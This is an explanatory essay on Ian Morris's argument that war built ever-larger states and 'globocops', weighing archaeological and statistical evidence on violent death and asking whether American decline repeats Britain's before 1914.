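# Ian Morris's "globocop" argument: American decline, revolutionary technology and the risk of great-power war

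## What a "globocop" is and how Morris says war produced it

A "globocop" is a state strong enough to police the world's sea lanes, trade and finance, and so to deter other states from going to war. The Stanford historian and archaeologist Ian Morris uses the word for Britain in the nineteenth century and for the United States since 1945, above all since 1989. In *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014), Morris argues that over about 10,000 years war has made humanity safer and richer, because it created large states whose rulers then suppressed violence inside them. He sees the globocop as a late product of the same process.

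Morris (2014), in *War, What Is It Good For?*, an essay adapted from the book, predicted that the United States would be losing control of the international order by the 2040s, at about the time when robots begin to take over the fighting. He compares this with the 1910s, when Britain was weakening and armies and navies had just acquired machine guns, aircraft and dreadnought battleships. He concluded that the next forty years, from the 2010s to the 2050s, "could be the most dangerous in history". He is less than certain of the comparison, however. In the slides for a lecture at the London School of Economics, *Each Age Gets the Bloodshed it Needs*, Morris (2016) asked whether Britain's breakdown would prove a good analogy for America's, and offered "in some ways" as one of the answers.

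### Caging and the stationary bandit

Morris starts with the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, soon after the English Civil War. Hobbes argued that people with only their own strength to protect them live in constant fear of violent death. His remedy was a government frightening enough to stop its subjects from using force on one another, which he named Leviathan after a monster in the Book of Job. Hobbes had little evidence about where such governments came from, but Morris thinks archaeology and anthropology now supply it.

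Morris sets out the general theory, which begins with farming, in *The Evolution of War* (2012), a paper in the journal *Cliodynamics*. After the last ice age, the plants and animals that people could domesticate were most plentiful in a belt of the Old World between roughly 20 and 35 degrees north, and in a second belt across Mexico and the Andes. Morris calls these regions the "lucky latitudes". By about 10,000 years ago, perhaps 80 to 90 percent of humans lived there.

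Foragers who lost a fight could usually move elsewhere, but farmers mostly could not, because other people already occupied the land around them and leaving meant giving up cleared fields, irrigation ditches and houses. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro called this "circumscription" in 1970, and the sociologist Michael Mann later renamed it "caging". The losers of a war stayed where they were and the winners absorbed them, often with much slaughter and enslavement. The first cities and centralised governments appeared around 3500 BCE in what is now southern Iraq and southwest Iran. Others followed in South Asia, East Asia and the Americas, generally three to four thousand years after people in each region had domesticated plants and animals. Regions developed states in much the same order as they had developed farming, which is one reason Morris gives geography a larger role than culture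 or individual leaders.

To explain why a conqueror would protect the people he had just conquered, Morris borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who treated all rulers as bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves. A stationary bandit stays, so he gains by keeping his victims alive and productive enough to rob again next year, as Labaree explains in *War! What Is It Good For?*, a blog post on the book. The ruler punishes a farmer who kills his neighbour and burns down the farm purely because the farmer has destroyed something the ruler could have taxed. In *E.G. Keogh Oration 2019*, a set of lectures to the Australian Army, Morris (2019) concedes that plenty of rulers have been terrible at this, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao. He claims only that enough of them were good at it over ten thousand years.

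Competition between states then pushed the process on. Around 3100 BCE the city of Uruk had a mudbrick wall nearly ten metres high and ten kilometres long, which its rulers could build because they could order their subjects to work on it. Bronze weapons, disciplined infantry, chariots and massed troops with iron arms each required a government able to organise more people and collect more revenue if a society was to use them well. In purely military terms these advances often cancelled out, as when foxes and rabbits both evolve to run faster. But the stronger governments remained and went on suppressing violence at home.

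Morris says that war is "pretty much the only way" humans have found to build such societies, though he names the European Union and the Australian Federation as debatable exceptions.

### Productive and counterproductive war

Morris calls war "productive" when it creates larger societies that are safer and richer in the long run, and "counterproductive" when it breaks large, safe societies into smaller, more violent ones. He applies both words to long cycles rather than single wars. In the podcast interview *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he borrowed a remark he attributes to Harry Truman, that a great president is right 51 percent of the time. In a productive period, slightly more than half of the wars lead towards bigger and stronger states, and many lead the other way. He calls the First World War highly counterproductive taken alone, yet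 he also treats it as one episode in a struggle from 1914 to 1989 in which an American world system replaced a British one. The theory is hard to test because nobody living through a war can tell which kind of cycle it belongs to, and a historian who can choose the length of the cycle can fit most wars into one.

Rome is Morris's main example of productive war. In the book's first chapter, he describes the battle of the Graupian Mountain in Scotland in AD 83. The Romans estimated that they killed about 10,000 Caledonians and lost 360 auxiliary soldiers. The Roman historian Tacitus wrote that before the battle the Caledonian leader Calgacus said of the Romans, "They make a wasteland and call it peace!" Morris contrasts this with the view of the orator Cicero, who had written more than a century earlier that the Greeks of Asia Minor should be glad to buy perpetual peace with their taxes.

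Morris sides with Cicero, at least about the long run. He grants that Roman writers had reasons to portray the people they conquered as savage, but Greek authors, including some who hated Rome, also described a world of pirates, failed states and civil wars before the conquest. At Danebury, a hillfort in southern England, attackers burned the gates twice, and around 100 BCE somebody dumped about a hundred bodies in pits, many with wounds from metal weapons. This is decent evidence that life before Rome was dangerous, but much weaker evidence of how far the danger fell afterwards.

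The counterexample is the age of the steppe nomads. For thousands of years the dry grasslands from Manchuria to Hungary had been a barrier to the farming empires. By the last centuries BCE the herders had bred bigger horses and the empires had grown rich enough to be worth raiding, so the grasslands became a base for mounted armies. Infantry could not catch them, so emperors needed cavalry, which they had to keep on distant frontiers and pay for with taxes from the richer core provinces. An army strong enough to protect the frontier might also be strong enough to overthrow the emperor. China's Han Empire broke up in 220 CE, and Rome fell apart between the fifth and seventh centuries. Until about 1400 new empires kept rising and collapsing across Eurasia's farming belt.

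Armies in this period were often far smaller than Rome's, and wars between states killed fewer people. But Morris thinks the overall rate of violent death rose, because raiding, feuding and murder returned wherever governments weakened. In his theory, the strength of the state matters much more than the size of its wars. The cycle ended when settled states stopped the horsemen with guns, and Europeans put guns on oceangoing ships and began to conquer much of the rest of the world.

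The political scientist Francis Fukuyama broadly accepts this account, but in Stanford Magazine's *On the Spoils of War* (2014) he asked Morris to state more clearly when war is productive. He pointed out that tribes in highland Papua New Guinea have fought one another for some 40,000 years without building states. He suggested that much depends on how well organised a society must be to use the weapons of the day. Small nomadic groups could master the horse, but only complex and wealthy societies could master the gun. Labaree raises a different difficulty, citing Morris's Stanford colleague Walter Scheidel, who argues that Europe modernised first because no empire replaced Rome, which left many small states competing to survive. If Scheidel is right, the wars that Morris counts as counterproductive may have done more for later prosperity than another Roman Empire would have.

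### The estimated rates of violent death

The theory depends on a long fall in the rate of violent death, meaning the share of people who die by violence, murder included. Morris gives five figures:

| Period | Share dying violently | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Stone Age societies | 10–20 percent | Estimates by anthropologists and archaeologists, partly from foraging peoples of recent centuries |
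| Ancient empires, late first millennium BCE | 2–5 percent | Morris's own guess |
| Eurasia's farming belt, 200–1400 CE | 5–10 percent | Morris's own "guesstimate" |
| Twentieth century | 1–2 percent | Death tolls set against the number of people who lived |
| 2010s | 0.7 percent | World Health Organization |

The twentieth-century figure of 1 to 2 percent comes from dividing the 100 to 200 million people killed by wars, genocides and famines that governments caused by the about 10 billion people who lived at some point in the century. Dividing by the 2.5 billion people alive in 1945 would instead give 4 to 8 percent. Using everyone who lived in the century allows a closer comparison with the Stone Age figure, which is also the share of people whose lives end in violence. The comparison is still imperfect, because roughly six billion of the 10 billion were alive when the century ended and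 some of them would die violently later.

Morris had no statistics for the ancient empires. He reasoned that their rate of violent death must have fallen between 2 percent, the top of the modern range, and 10 percent, the bottom of the prehistoric one, and guessed, "for what it is worth", that it was nearer the modern end. This reasoning assumes that the empires were safer than Stone Age societies, so the result cannot also be evidence that they were. He estimated the medieval range similarly, placing it above the ancient guess and below the Stone Age estimate.

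Morris acknowledges that few reliable statistics exist for any period before 1500, even in Europe. He expects skeletons to settle the matter one day, because bones often keep the marks of lethal wounds. The early results he cites are mixed. A 2012 study of skulls at Tel Aviv University found little change in violence over six thousand years, while a 2013 study of skeletons from Peru found more violence in periods when larger states were forming. The second result fits his view that building states is bloody, but it does not test whether peace follows. Morris also argues that his case does not need exact numbers. Even if the rate of violent death fell by half between the Stone Age and the ancient empires, rather than by the three-quarters he estimates, he would still consider the change momentous. Critics dispute his Stone Age figure, and the size of the decline depends on it.

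### From Leviathan to globocop

For most of history, a ruler who wanted to pacify more people had to conquer them. Morris thinks this changed in the eighteenth century, when ships and navies became good enough for a government to control the open sea, and trade became large enough to make a country rich without conquest. In a *Washington Post* essay, reprinted in Gulf News as *In the long run, wars make us safer and richer*, he credits the economist Adam Smith with seeing the problem that followed. Markets work best when governments stay out of them, but they don't work at all unless some government enforces the rules and keeps trade open. A Leviathan can do that within one country, but trade between countries needed what Morris calls a "super-Leviathan".

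Britain took on the role of globocop after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. It still ruled India and other colonies directly, but its wealth depended more on keeping the seas open for its commerce, an arrangement Morris calls "liberal empire". The navy and London's financial institutions made it expensive to challenge the British order and profitable to trade within it, and most governments chose to trade. Britain had still won this position through war. Napoleon's attempt to unite Europe by force killed as many as five million people, and Britain could not have kept its place if he had succeeded. The United States built a similar system after 1945 while conquering far less territory.

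A globocop has much weaker control than a Leviathan, which claims the sole right to use force within its borders and can tax, disarm and punish the people who live there. Other states keep their own armies, taxes and laws under a globocop, so peace depends on what each government expects to happen if it attacks someone. Morris writes that no competent nineteenth-century government would have broken the peace without feeling confident that Britain would at least stay neutral. Such expectations can change quickly, even when the globocop's strength has changed very little.

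When a stationary bandit's subjects grow rich, he collects more tax, and they have no army to turn against him, but a globocop's trading partners can use their new wealth to buy warships. Morris makes a version of this point in Gulf News, arguing that for both Britain and the United States, the better the globocop did its job, the harder the job became.

Wars continued under the British globocop. Between 1815 and 1914 the United States and China fought terrible civil wars, and European armies invaded much of Africa and Asia. Morris claims that there were fewer wars than in earlier centuries and that the overall rate of violent death fell. Ordinary Leviathans in Europe and the colonies were also growing stronger in these years, and presumably caused some of that fall. His figures do not separate their contribution from the British navy's.

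### Why nuclear weapons rule out one more productive war

Morris argues that war has built ever larger Leviathans but cannot unite the whole world under one government, because a nuclear war would be too destructive. In a 1983 American war game, every simulated nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union spread from military targets to cities. In the simulations, about half a billion people died in the first days and as many again in the following weeks and months, which would have left little for a winner to absorb. A billion deaths on top of the twentieth century's 100 to 200 million would have raised its rate of violent death to 11 or 12 percent, back within the Stone Age range.

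Morris says that by the 1980s many people thought only a world government could prevent nuclear war, but history seemed to show that only a productive war could create one. In his view, the two superpowers escaped this trap by competing in other ways. Proxy wars killed about ten million people between 1946 and 1989, but the United States won the larger contest by giving its citizens and allies a higher standard of living.

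Morris does not think nuclear weapons have made great-power war impossible. He told Wiblin and Harris that these weapons had made such a war far more destructive, and that governments had responded by looking for ways to get what they wanted without risking nuclear retaliation. As rivals come to see the globocop as weaker, he said, they become more willing to take the risk. The 2012 paper leaves two outcomes open. War may be becoming a less violent form of competition, or productive war may be about to turn into counterproductive war on an unprecedented scale.

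Since no conqueror can now replace the globocop with a world Leviathan, Morris told his Australian audience that everyone should do what they can to preserve an order under a competent globocop, which "inevitably means the United States". He added that it could not last forever.

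## Did war and strong states make people safer?

Morris's theory requires life without states to have been very violent. He estimates that 10 to 20 percent of Stone Age people died violently. The psychologist Steven Pinker's well-known estimate in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), that about 15 percent of prehistoric people died in war, falls within that range. Pinker averaged 21 archaeological cases from lists by Lawrence Keeley and Samuel Bowles. The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson re-examined those cases in *Pinker's List* (2013) and concluded that they are a selection of the bloodiest sites.

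### Skeletons and living societies

Archaeologists look for arrow points lodged in bone, unhealed skull fractures, broken forearms and mass burials. Many such signs in one cemetery leave little doubt about war. Ferguson explained in *War Before History* (2008) that a single skeleton with an arrow point in it is harder to interpret, because the person could have been murdered, executed or shot by accident during a hunt. Archaeologists have also mistaken damage after death for wounds, and they can miss killings because many leave no mark on bone.

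Estimates of violent death at Jebel Sahaba, a very old cemetery in Nubia, vary widely with how researchers judge the evidence. The usual count is 24 violent deaths among 59 people, or 41 percent, because stone pieces lay in or beside 24 skeletons. But about half of the pieces were plain chips and flakes, and some lay inside skulls that had no entry wound. The bone specialist Robert Jurmain counted only four violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons, about 10 percent. A similar cemetery just across the Nile had one likely victim of violence among its 39 skeletons.

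Ferguson rejects some of Pinker's cases because they contain a single killing, which is not enough to show war. This objection matters little to Morris's argument, because he counts murders as well. The charge that the cases are selective is more serious for him, since unusually violent cemeteries cannot show the average level of violence for a whole era. Ferguson's wider survey of Europe and the Near East found that war began in scattered places among people who had not had it before, and grew as societies became larger, more settled and more hierarchical. The blog post *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence* summarises work by Haas and Piscitelli, who see little reliable sign of war anywhere before about 8000 BC. The post argues that Pinker's critics also overstate their certainty.

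If Ferguson is right, Morris could keep part of his argument. War would still have become common once farmers could no longer easily move away from conflict, and states might still have reduced it later. But war would have declined from a peak that settled life had produced, and states would have been solving a fairly recent problem.

Other scholars defend the high estimates. Peter Turchin, in *The war over war*, cites Keeley's finding that death rates from war were about ten times higher in societies without states. In *Steve Pinker on John Horgan's view of war* (2016), Pinker argued against the claim that war is a recent invention, doubting that scattered remains from thinly spread bands could be "overwhelming evidence" for anything. The same doubt applies to his own 15 percent estimate.

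Evidence from recent societies is also difficult to interpret. The best-known case is the Yanomami of the Amazon, mainly because of Napoleon Chagnon's fieldwork. In *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami*, Ferguson (2015) disputes their use as a guide to human nature. Steel tools and other Western goods had reached them, and villages fought partly over who controlled the supply. The Yanomami also grow much of their food in gardens. Their wars are therefore some evidence about life without a government, but weaker evidence about foragers 15,000 years ago.

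Morris accepts that skeletal evidence is hard to interpret. He told Wiblin and Harris that researchers should compare like with like, for instance by counting only clearly fatal skull injuries across large samples from similar settings. Undetectable killings would then matter less, because every period has them. In an interview with Cicero Magazine, he said that this would probably take millions of skeletons. He guaranteed that his own numbers were wrong and said the question was by how much. An error of 10 percent would not trouble him, but one of 20 or 30 percent would be "uncomfortable". By comparison, the two counts at Jebel Sahaba differ by a factor of four.

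### Why a low average can hide a large risk

Suppose that about 10 million people die in an ordinary year, 70,000 of them violently. That is 0.7 percent, the same as Morris's figure for the 2010s. Suppose also that each year brings a 1 percent chance of a war that kills 100 million. The chance of getting through seventy years without such a war is 0.99 to the seventieth power, or about 49 percent. So about half the time, a historian looking back over seventy years would find that only 0.7 percent of deaths were violent. But the rare wars add an average of one million deaths a year, so the long-run toll of violence is about fifteen times what the historian measured.

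Real wars seem to behave somewhat like this. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb found that the distribution of death tolls has an extremely fat tail, which means that a few huge wars account for much of the killing. They estimated the shape parameter, which measures how fat the tail is, at about 1.5. At 1 or above, the average death toll per war would be infinite.

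An infinite average is impossible, because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore set an upper limit H, the world's 7.2 billion people in 2015, and a lower limit L, and replaced each death toll Y with

φ(Y) = L − H · log((H − Y) / (H − L)).

This barely changes most death tolls but stretches those near H towards infinity, so standard methods for extreme events apply. They then reversed the transformation to get a finite average. With past tolls scaled up to today's population, the recorded wars above 145,000 deaths killed 17.7 million people on average. The estimated true average was 36.9 million, about twice as many, because the worst possible wars have not happened yet.

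Cirillo and Taleb also measured the gaps between wars. On the raw figures, wars that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one prove very little. This argument is weaker on the scaled figures, where the average gap is only 35 years. If such wars arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of a sixty-year gap is about 52 percent on the raw figures and 18 percent on the scaled ones. The scaled figures are closer to Morris's question, because he is interested in the share of people who die violently. Cirillo and Taleb object that scaling inflates ancient wars, but even on the scaled figures they find no statistical proof of a decline. They present this as a refutation of the "long peace" since 1945, although they also concede that the data count neither for nor against a lasting change. In *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo concluded more carefully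 that the present Pax Americana is too little to establish a more peaceful era.

In a 2018 article in *Science Advances*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the peace since 1945 is evidence that the pattern of war has changed. He used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to simulate histories in which wars start at a constant rate, about one every 1.91 years, and the distribution of their sizes stays the same. He explains the method again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). Most of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1945. The post-war pattern, with a large war every 12.8 years, would have to continue for about another hundred years to fall outside 95 percent of the simulations. On the same assumptions, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War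 is 43 percent per century.

Clauset's period covers the height of British power, the two world wars and most of the American era, and a single constant rate fits all of it. This is some evidence against the theory that globocops make large wars rarer. But 95 wars are a small sample, and Clauset says a real change could go undetected if it was not dramatic. He told Nautilus, in *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, that a model which included who fought, where and why might shorten the wait for evidence of a change. He also counts deaths in absolute numbers. World population grew more than fivefold over these years, so a constant toll would mean a falling risk for each person.

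In *No true war is bad?*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the economist John Quiggin (2019) adds that Morris's argument has a survivorship problem. Morris cites the fall in violent deaths while admitting that a nuclear war could kill billions. If that war had already happened, nobody would be writing newspaper essays about rising life expectancy. People who have avoided a nuclear war will look back on a safe period even if they avoided it only by luck.

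Morris does not claim that the decline is permanent. He told Wiblin and Harris that no outcome is guaranteed, and that a great-power war was "spectacularly more likely" in 2022 than twenty years earlier. The statistics are therefore stronger evidence against the view that humanity has outgrown war than against Morris's view. Morris and Clauset disagree about whether the odds of war change over time, and two centuries of data are not enough to settle the question.

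### Whether war was the cause

The military historian Jeremy Black (2014), reviewing the book in *Times Higher Education*, admired its range but found its account "overly monocausal", with "a habit of using concurrence to demonstrate cause". Wars, states, trade and technology grew together for long stretches, and Morris usually treats war as the cause of the other three.

Stephen Davies argues in Reason's *Blood and Leviathan* that human inventiveness produced war in the first place, so it cannot simply be a product of the states that war built. He thinks the empires before 1450 kept failing because population outgrew the food supply, whereas Morris blames mounted nomads. Medieval Europe fragmented even though no major nomad invasion reached it between 955 and 1240, and central power in Japan collapsed after the fourteenth century with no nomads involved. The military historian Martin van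 Creveld (2014) similarly objects in *What War is Good For* that China arguably outshone every other civilisation under the Tang, Song and Ming dynasties, mostly in the centuries that Morris assigns to counterproductive war. He adds that Morris gives notes only for quotations, so readers cannot check some of the data.

Morris does have causal evidence. He told Cicero Magazine that violence rises when a Leviathan's oversight disappears, and gave Iraq in 2014 as an example. If killing returns when a government is removed, the government was probably preventing it. This is a good reason to think that working states suppress violence, but it doesn't show that only war could have built them.

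Quiggin, who had read Morris's newspaper essay but not the book, accused him of a "no true Scotsman" argument, which protects a generalization by redefining its terms to exclude counterexamples. Quiggin says Morris sets aside a thousand years in which war broke up large states and returns with relief to the wars that built them. Davies goes further, arguing that if productive and counterproductive wars differ only in their outcomes, something other than war must determine those outcomes, so war is not the root cause.

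Morris's partial answer is that a rich and peaceful empire tempts anyone still willing to use force, much as a single hawk does very well in a population of doves. This explains why a productive period might end, but he still has to wait for the outcome before he can label a war productive or counterproductive.

Quiggin also sees no trend towards bigger states since Rome, whose former territory now holds two or three dozen countries, but this goes too far. In *Wars, Rulers, Rationality*, Michael Mann (2023) counts more than 300 states in Europe falling to about 30 by the twentieth century, and over 200 in sixteenth-century Japan becoming one. The trend reversed only recently. Van Creveld counts about sixty states at the end of the Second World War and three times as many now.

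The reversal raises the hardest problem for the theory because, by Morris's own figures, violent death kept falling while the empires were breaking up. One explanation is that a modern state's competence matters more than its size. The Scandinavian countries are small and among the safest in the world. Van Creveld names Singapore, Malta and Israel as new states with relatively little violence at home. The campaign group World BEYOND War points out in *War Is Good for Us, Dumb New Book Claims* that larger nations do not tend to have lower murder rates. Another possible explanation is that people obey a government more willingly when they regard it as their own.

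Morris can reply that small states are safe because a larger power protects them. In a review quoted in The Dish's *What War Is Good For* (2014), David Crane describes the European Union as "hiding behind the American Leviathan". American military protection may be why Denmark can live without fear of invasion, but it does not explain Copenhagen's low murder rate.

### Rulers who misjudge the cost

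Morris took the word "caging" from the sociologist Mann, whose 2023 article draws on a study of wars from the Roman Republic to the invasion of Ukraine. Mann finds no long-term trend towards more or less war when he counts civil and colonial wars along with wars between states. This does not directly contradict Morris, who counts murder as well as war. Their larger disagreement is about how rulers decide whether to fight. A globocop keeps the peace by making the consequences of war too severe, which works only if rulers recognize those consequences.

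Mann argues that in almost every political system a handful of people decide whether to go to war, and that pride, fear, ideology and domestic rivalries distort their judgement. He cites a study of 49 wars from 1816 to 1965, in which the side that started the war won 34 times. Half of those victories came from attacks by great powers on weak ones, which succeeded 17 times out of 18. When great powers fought each other, the side that started the war won three times and lost five. Another study found that initiators won 46 wars, lost 45 and drew six, and that they lost all nine of the largest.

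These results weaken Morris's account of great-power war more than his account of war in general. Seventeen wins out of 18 suggest that rulers can calculate quite well when the target is weak. Studies of wars that happened also leave out the wars that rulers considered and rejected, which are the cases where deterrence worked. Mann himself notes that years of peace have far outnumbered years of war, but he denies that a dominant power reliably keeps the peace. He writes that American dominance brought peace to Western Europe but not to the Middle East or Latin America, and that such dominance is too rare to be the main cause of peace.

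Morris's argument allows for reckless rulers. He compares history to natural selection, which changes animals without their understanding it. On this view, Hitler could exploit his neighbours' fear of war for a while, but he kept going until the rest of the world crushed him. In the University of Colorado Boulder's summary (2018), Clauset takes a somewhat similar view, that individuals shape particular wars but the international system limits their effect on the long-run pattern. But selection works by letting reckless rulers fail, and with nuclear weapons one such failure could be catastrophic. Mann's evidence therefore makes Morris's warning more persuasive but weakens the case for his remedy, a stronger globocop.

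### Whether the theory excuses empire

Morris writes that European conquest devastated many places but that, on the whole, the conquerors began "making their subjects' lives safer and richer". He says the same of the losers of productive wars in general, in the very long run. Mann answers that conquest benefited rulers, merchants and settlers, but certainly not the people they exploited, enslaved or exterminated. Prospect's *Book review* (2014), which is friendly to Morris, says that the European empires killed millions, and their diseases even more, before the survivors could enjoy any imperial peace. A rate of violent death does not include those deaths from disease.

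World BEYOND War compares the argument to a defence of slavery. It argues that even if slaves built the pyramids, it would not follow that slavery was the only way to build them, or that it would be a good way to maintain them now.

Morris replies that he is not praising the conquerors. He told Wiblin and Harris that governments are not run by saints and that the people who created them were "masters of violence", cynical exploiters whose subjects became safer as a side effect. He was equally blunt about the Atlantic economy, in which Europeans shipped Africans to the Americas to produce wealth for Europe. This answers the charge that he admires empire, but not Mann's question about who gained and who suffered, because the people who died in the conquest were not the ones who later lived in safety.

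### What the forecast needs from the theory

Morris's forecast depends on narrower claims than his theory does: that American power now deters war between great powers, that this power is shrinking, and that new weapons make its decline more dangerous. These claims could all be true even if Stone Age life was peaceful and the Roman Empire did not make people safer.

Without the theory, though, Morris would lose his general reason for expecting a globocop to keep the peace. He would have only two examples, Britain and the United States, and there is a strong rival explanation for the peace under the second. The Prospect reviewer believes that nuclear weapons alone prevented a third world war during the Cold War. If so, American decline matters less than Morris thinks, as long as nuclear deterrence holds.

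Even a reader who rejects the whole theory has reason to worry, because at Clauset's constant rate there is about a one in five chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War in any forty years, with or without a globocop. To show that the decades up to the 2050s are more dangerous than that, Morris needs evidence that the odds rise when a globocop weakens, and his only completed example is Britain before 1914.

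## Does American decline repeat Britain's before 1914?

Morris's argument from British history to the American future has five premises:

1. A globocop deters war by making it cost more than an attacker could hope to gain.
2. The trade that the globocop protects makes other countries richer, and some of them grow faster than it does.
3. Its lead shrinks until it can no longer afford to deter everyone.
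4. A challenger then decides that war is no longer its worst option, or a small crisis grows into a large war because nobody knows whether the globocop will act.
5. The United States is on the same path.

Morris has stated the conclusion with varying confidence. In the book, he wrote that if the decades from the 2010s to the 2050s "do unfold like the forty between the 1870s and the 1910s", then "they will be the most dangerous in history". In 2019 he told the Australian Army that the next forty years "promise to be the most dangerous in history", although in the last lecture of the same series he said only that this was likely. The book's conditional claim can be true even if the United States never follows Britain's path, but the 2019 claim depends on all five premises.

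Morris's argument resembles two better-known theories. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that great wars are most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state, an idea now called power transition theory. Graham Allison of Harvard calls a similar danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of Athens's rise. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Organski and Allison focus mainly on two rivals, but Morris's globocop restrains everybody, so its weakening could lead to a war that neither it nor its main challenger starts. He also thinks the globocop brings about its own decline by doing its job well.

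### What the growth figures show

In 2019, Morris used growth figures to show that both globocops had enriched their rivals. The yearly rates and relative gains in this table are calculated from his totals.

| Period | Economy | Total growth | Growth per year | Gain relative to the globocop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1914 | Britain (globocop) | 6-fold | 1.8% | – |
| 1815–1914 | Germany | 9-fold | 2.2% | 1.5 times |
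| 1815–1914 | United States | more than 40-fold | at least 3.8% | at least 6.7 times |
| 1988–2018 | United States (globocop) | 2-fold | 2.3% | – |
| 1988–2018 | China | 6.5-fold | 6.4% | 3.25 times |

Germany gained on Britain by about 0.4 percent a year, while China gained on the United States by about 4 percent a year. If a rival's faster growth is what makes a globocop's position dangerous, America's position has worsened much faster than Britain's did.

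Morris's figure for China is probably too low, though a higher one would strengthen his argument. Xinhua's *China's economy accelerates over past 70 years* (2019) gives average official growth of 9.4 percent a year from 1979 to 2018. At that rate, an economy becomes nearly fifteen times as large in thirty years. Some economists think the official statistics exaggerate China's growth, which might explain the gap, but Morris gave no source for his number.

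A bigger problem for Morris is that the United States gained far more on Britain than Germany did, yet it never went to war with Britain after 1815 and joined the British side in both world wars. Growth alone therefore does not show which rival will fight, and the figures do not show how much of the growth came from the British trading system. Germany became a single state only in 1871, and both its exports and the wars that unified it helped make it a rival.

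The Yale historian Odd Arne Westad also compares the present with the years before 1914 in his book *The Coming Storm* (2026). In the Stimson Center's podcast interview *Arne Westad* (2026), the host, Peter Slezkine, asked him why China could not be the new United States instead of the new Germany. Westad answered that an ocean separated the United States from the quarrels that started the First World War, whereas Taiwan, Korea and the South China Sea are all in China's own region. This is a good reason to prefer the German comparison, but it rests on geography, not on the growth of trade.

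### Britain's record in Europe

In *Once and Future Warfare*, a list of questions about the future of war, Morris wrote that few governments between 1815 and 1914 dared to fight without British approval. This claim fits continental Europe badly. The British navy protected trade around the world, but British governments mostly kept out of European quarrels, and peace on the continent depended on a rough balance among the great powers.

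That balance broke down four times while Britain was at or near the height of its power. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56, France fought Austria in 1859, Prussia fought Austria in 1866, and Prussia and its German allies fought France in 1870–71. For the next 43 years, as Britain's lead shrank, no two European great powers fought each other. Morris's theory would lead us to expect roughly the opposite.

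Morris's weaker claim, that governments needed to be confident of British neutrality before they attacked, fits some of these wars better. Prussia had good reason to be confident of it in 1866 and 1870. But if Britain deterred only the wars it was willing to enter, we can infer little from its strength unless we also know its intentions.

### Why war came in 1914

In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia with German support, Russia mobilised to defend Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia and France and invaded Belgium. Britain then declared war on Germany. In Morris's explanation, Britain could no longer afford to deter every challenger, so German leaders decided that fighting Britain was no longer their worst option.

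Britain had lost ground economically. Its share of world manufacturing fell from 23 percent in 1890 to 13.5 percent in 1913, according to a review of Westad's book in the Claremont Review of Books. But it still had 45 battleships in 1914 to Germany's 26, and Westad rejects the idea that the British navy was in serious trouble. German leaders were acting partly out of fear that their own country would fall behind. They were worried about Russia, which was growing quickly, and some thought it better to fight soon than to wait.

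They also hoped that Britain would stay out. Britain had deliberately left unclear whether it would defend France, which made the gamble look less reckless in Berlin. In *Warning Without Remedy*, a blog post on the book, Pearson quotes Westad's judgement that once Austria had attacked, only a clear and public British commitment to France and Russia could have prevented a world war. If that is right, Britain's ambiguity mattered at least as much as its relative decline. This supports the part of Morris's fourth premise about uncertainty, but counts against the part about Germany knowingly choosing to fight a weakened Britain.

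*A Rising Power & the Coming of a Great War* (2014), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, puts still more weight on human error. It argues that the leaders' own bad choices caused the war and that no forces beyond their control pushed them into it. Two of those leaders came to think otherwise, though they had an obvious motive to do so because it reduced their own blame. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later regarded the war as inevitable, and the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, said in 1918 that probably no individual could have stopped it.

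Westad's view lies between these two. He thinks rivalry, fear and several regional conflicts had made a world war increasingly likely, though never certain, and that without the assassination something else would probably have started one before long. He pays more attention than Allison to why particular people chose war. He thinks Germany's fatal mistake was its alliance with Austria-Hungary, a declining neighbour whose quarrels Germany took on.

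### Other explanations for peace since 1945

The political scientist William Wohlforth supports Morris's view that American dominance keeps the peace. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), he argued that a world with one dominant power is both durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was an American failure to stay involved. Christopher Fettweis disagrees. In a paper on the decline of armed conflict since the Cold War, he finds the theoretical and empirical case that American hegemony caused the decline "rather thin", and concludes that the peace should long outlast American dominance.

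Mueller (2020), in *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth*, offers a different cause: people in rich countries stopped admiring war. Before 1914, serious European and American writers often described war between states as noble, cleansing and progressive, and peace as corrupting. After the First World War hardly anyone did. Mueller's best example is France and Germany, which had fought each other repeatedly. He finds nobody in either country since 1945 who has proposed doing it again, and he doubts that either needed American troops to prevent it. He also notes that Soviet archives have revealed no serious plans for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, so there may have been little for the United States to deter.

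Mueller acknowledges two exceptions to the change in attitudes, Japan and Hitler, but they are very large ones. If one man in power could take Germany to war against the wishes of most Europeans, widespread dislike of war offers limited protection, particularly in dictatorships. Mueller also wrote in 2020 that fears of an assertive Russia upsetting world order were overdrawn, less than two years before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

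Nuclear weapons and democracy are the other main possible explanations for the peace. Democracies very rarely fight one another, which may explain much of the peace among the United States, Western Europe and Japan without any globocop. This is little help with China, which is not a democracy, but nuclear weapons give the American and Chinese governments a strong reason to avoid war whichever country is ahead. Both causes probably worked together with American power, and nobody has found a convincing way to measure how much each contributed.

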